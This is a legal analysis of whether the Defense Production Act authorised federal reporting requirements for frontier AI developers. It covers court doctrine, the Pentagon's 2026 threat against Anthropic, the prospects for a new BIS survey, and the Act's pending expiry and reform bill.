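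The terms of the review remain secret. Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer at the advocacy group Protect Democracy, states in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the White House told reporters on August 3 that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents, participants or legal basis. Protect Democracy requested the records from BIS and three other agencies on August 7, had received none by September 1, and sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new frontier models are already going through the review. In *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), senators urged the administration in August to work with Congress on a public, statutory framework. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's "Trump Administration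 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026).

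## Did the Defense Production Act authorise the reports, and could it be used again?

BIS made its legal case in the preamble to the September 2024 proposal. Section 705 covers information used to enforce or administer the Act, whose purpose is to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. BIS therefore had to show that reports about AI models served that purpose.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly to include military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". A second sentence of the definition adds disaster preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". BIS quoted only the first sentence in the Federal Register, though the second would have helped its case. The Act counts computer systems as critical infrastructure if losing them would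 cripple national security, and companies had to report tests of whether their models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

BIS started from products that already used AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used it to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and security companies used it to respond to cyberattacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve all of these products, and argued that defense suppliers would have to adopt them to keep up with foreign competitors. It concluded that the government needed to know:

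- how many American companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, so that it could step in if defense suppliers might go without;
- how developers trained and tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could injure or kill people;
- how developers protected their models, because an attacker might disable or manipulate one that the military relied on;
- what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that the government could prepare for adversaries who used them.

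BIS's evidence was fairly thin. It cited company web pages about AI-piloted aircraft, sensors and security software, and its claims about foundation models were predictions. The last item, terrorists' use of chatbots, is also the furthest from production, since it has little to do with whether factories can supply the Army. It fits better under homeland security, which the Act's definition of national defense names separately.

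### Production and emergency

Opponents of the order, quoted in Politico in January 2024, objected that the Act "is about production… not restriction" and that AI did not present a national emergency. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, calls both arguments "legally dubious".

On production, they answer that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as shaping the parts. They also point to a 2018 survey in which BIS used section 705 to study the supply chain of the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft. The survey report spent more than ten pages on what manufacturers paid for physical and cyber security, and questions about how a developer protects its model weights are fairly similar. The objection also misdescribes section 4.2(a), which required disclosure but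 imposed no restrictions.

Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, makes a more careful version of the production argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra notes that presidents have used the Act to secure tangible goods in short supply, such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines, while the order sought "abstract knowledge" about a technology that was not scarce. This describes Titles I and III well, but section 705 lets the government collect knowledge whether or not anything is scarce. Officials often survey an industry to find out whether a shortage is coming.

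The emergency argument is even weaker. Bullock and colleagues point out that section 705 does not mention an emergency and at most requires the information to be relevant to national defense. They think AI very likely meets that test, partly because a White House council had already listed "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" among the technologies potentially significant to national security. Mehra herself quotes Congress's statement that the Act should help meet defense needs in peacetime as well as in emergencies.

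### The connection to national defense

Mehra's main argument is about the order's aims. She concedes that section 705 is broad and that Biden could plausibly rely on it. But the information must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, which she takes to mean that it must help the government secure goods and services for national defense. She thinks Biden instead wanted the reports to prepare future regulation of AI.

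Mehra draws her test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. President Bill Clinton had used the Procurement Act, which governs government purchasing, to penalize federal contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. That law also gives the president wide discretion, but she reads the decision as requiring a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. An order that merely might do some good would not pass. Under this test, the government would have to show how each report from an AI developer helps it supply the national defense.

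*Reich* helps her argument mainly by confirming that courts can review a president's use of a broadly worded statute. It is less useful as a precedent against section 4.2, because the judges struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law, and no comparable statute protected AI developers from having to report.

More seriously, Mehra takes Biden's aims from the order's general introduction. To show that the reports were not about defense, she quotes passages on ethical development, labels for AI-generated content, discrimination and the displacement of workers. Those passages come from sections 1 and 2, which introduce the whole order, including many parts that had nothing to do with the Act. Section 4.2(a) states the purpose of the reports themselves, which was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and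 the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra also does not address the defense rationale that BIS had published four months before her brief.

The argument is stronger against particular questions than against the whole reporting requirement. Information about planned models and security fits easily into a study of what industry can supply. But the 2024 survey also seems to have included a question about when a company would pause development, and the government's need for that information is harder to explain. BIS could answer that a defense supplier needs to know whether a developer might suddenly withdraw a model. A court would have to decide whether that was the real reason, or whether BIS was gathering material for safety regulation that Congress had not passed.

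Mehra would still allow some uses of the Act for AI. She suggests that Trump could lawfully require companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to protect against foreign adversaries. She would even let him require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. That goes further than section 4.2(a), which did not require companies to train or test anything. Her disagreement with Biden is therefore partly about the reasons he gave, and a president could answer much of her objection by explicitly tying the same questions to foreign threats.

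### Was the reporting duty a major question?

Mehra also suggests that the order might have failed under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress before reading general wording in a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject a regulation that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to agencies' regulations, but Mehra thinks they could extend it to an executive order that tells an agency what to do. In any case, BIS's quarterly reporting scheme would itself have been a regulation.

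To show economic significance, she cites the cost of preparing detailed disclosures and the possibility that compliance would delay new products, but gives no dollar figures. A rough estimate suggests the cost was small. At $500 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected come to $2.5 million, shared among some of the world's richest companies. Delay was also unlikely to cost much, because developers did not have to wait for BIS's approval.

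As evidence of political significance, she cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. Those bills show that AI policy mattered a great deal to voters and politicians, but the major questions doctrine concerns the power that the executive claims. Here the executive claimed the power to collect information, which section 705 expressly grants. Courts have used the doctrine against much larger claims of power. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

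It would matter much more if an administration tried to make developers get permission rather than just report. Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing statutes could not support a full licensing system for frontier models, which would almost certainly need a new law. A rule that made developers wait until BIS was satisfied with their answers would be a step towards licensing, and the argument from section 705's plain wording would not cover it.

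### Reporting with no end date

Bullock and colleagues are troubled that companies would have had to report indefinitely. Commerce had already studied the American AI industry in 1994, but earlier surveys were one-off, whereas Biden wanted continuing reports. They think this requirement, together with the use of section 705 in peacetime, raises "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach".

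Bullock and colleagues cite President George H. W. Bush's statement on signing a renewal of the Act in October 1992. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the statement is not binding. It also carries less weight since Congress passed the 2003 amendment on industry studies, which is not limited to wartime.

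Still, that amendment refers to "studies", and a study normally ends. BIS tried to address this by describing its plan as an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry". The older wording of section 705 probably helps BIS more, because it lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and neither phrase has a time limit. BIS also has a practical reason to ask more than once, since a new model can appear every few months. A court could accept all this and still find that a permanent duty on a few named kinds of company looks more like regulation than research.

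BIS never imposed that permanent duty. The January 2024 questionnaire was a single survey of one industry under existing regulations, so it is much easier to defend than the proposed rule.

### Opposition without a ruling

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned the legality of section 4.2 within months of the order. In February 2024, the attorneys general of Utah and 19 other states did the same in a comment to NIST, although NIST had asked about other sections. Representative Jay Obernolte and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation pressed the issue later that year.

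Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit against section 4.2 by July 2024, and no court appears to have ruled on it before Trump revoked the order six months later. The foundation's suit against Commerce sought records and did not challenge the reporting requirement. A company that had received the survey would have had the clearest right to sue, but none is known to have done so. After the revocation, there was no continuing requirement to challenge.

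### The threat to use Title I against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened a much more coercive use of the Act than the reporting requirement. At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he said he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic did not want its model Claude used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but Hegseth had since ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

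*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) infers that Hegseth meant Title I of the Act. The government could have used Section 705 to make Anthropic describe Claude, but it might be able to use Title I to make the company supply Claude on terms it had refused. Rozenshtein calls this use of Title I "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirement, which Republicans had called "overreach".

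How far Title I reaches depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. It could also rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it offers no customer an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's breadth slightly favors the government here. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the government's case would be harder to make, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to make something it does not already supply, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

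Rozenshtein thinks Biden's precedent both hurts and helps Anthropic. Because Biden had already used the Act for AI, the company would find it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI. But a power to demand information about a model does not imply a power to take or change it, so each demand still needs its own support in the statute. The precedent is also weak because no judge approved it. It shows only what one administration did and that at least some companies answered.

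Hegseth's threat supports the case BIS made in 2024. BIS had predicted that the military would come to depend on foundation models, and 17 months later the Pentagon was threatening to compel a developer to provide one. But as Rozenshtein observes, Hegseth was also calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military could not do without its technology.

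No order under Title I appears to have followed. The Pentagon instead used other laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld one of those designations in September 2026, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026).

### Could BIS send another AI survey?

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he withdrew an instruction to use section 705 but left the power in place. Obama's 2012 order still authorises Commerce to study industries, so BIS could send AI developers a new questionnaire without a new executive order.

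Trump changed parts of the 2012 order twice in 2026, in March and September. The September change lets the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). Neither change seems to have taken the survey power from Commerce, since BIS was still using it in November for the 3D-printing survey that Newsroom America reported.

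The rule against collecting data that another agency already holds could matter more for a new AI survey than it did in 2024. If developers are now giving officials early access to their models under Executive Order 14409, a company could object that the government already has what it needs. That objection would probably not cover training plans or the security of model weights, because early access to a nearly finished model does not necessarily reveal them.

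The more immediate problem is that the Act keeps nearing expiry. Congress let it reach its end date on September 30, 2025, and a law passed that November extended it to January 30, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Defense Situation Report* (2025). A later extension carried it to September 30, 2026. The next stopgap spending bill moved the date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in early September.

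Another stopgap funding bill is the most likely outcome in December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House has suggested an extension to March 31, while some Democrats prefer February. Unless Congress includes the Act in that bill or renews it separately, section 705 will lapse, because the expiry clause exempts only a few parts of Title VII, such as those on voluntary agreements and foreign investment.

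A longer renewal could also narrow the power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill that a committee sent to the full House in April, would extend the Act to 2031 and amend section 705 in several ways:

| | Current law | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Information the president may demand | "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "Necessary" |
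| Information for industry studies | Obtained "in order to" perform them | "Essential to" performing them |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban | Banned |
| Maximum fine for refusing | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The bill would also send every lawsuit over the Act directly to the appeals court that decided *Reich*.

None of the amendments to section 705 mentions AI, but they would affect a future AI survey. At present, a company challenging a survey has to persuade a court to second-guess a judgment that Congress left to the president. If the words "in his discretion" were removed, judges could more easily ask whether the government needed each answer. BIS could probably still justify questions about computing capacity, planned models and security, but it would have more trouble justifying the catch-all item it added in 2024. The higher fine would make little difference to a frontier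 developer.
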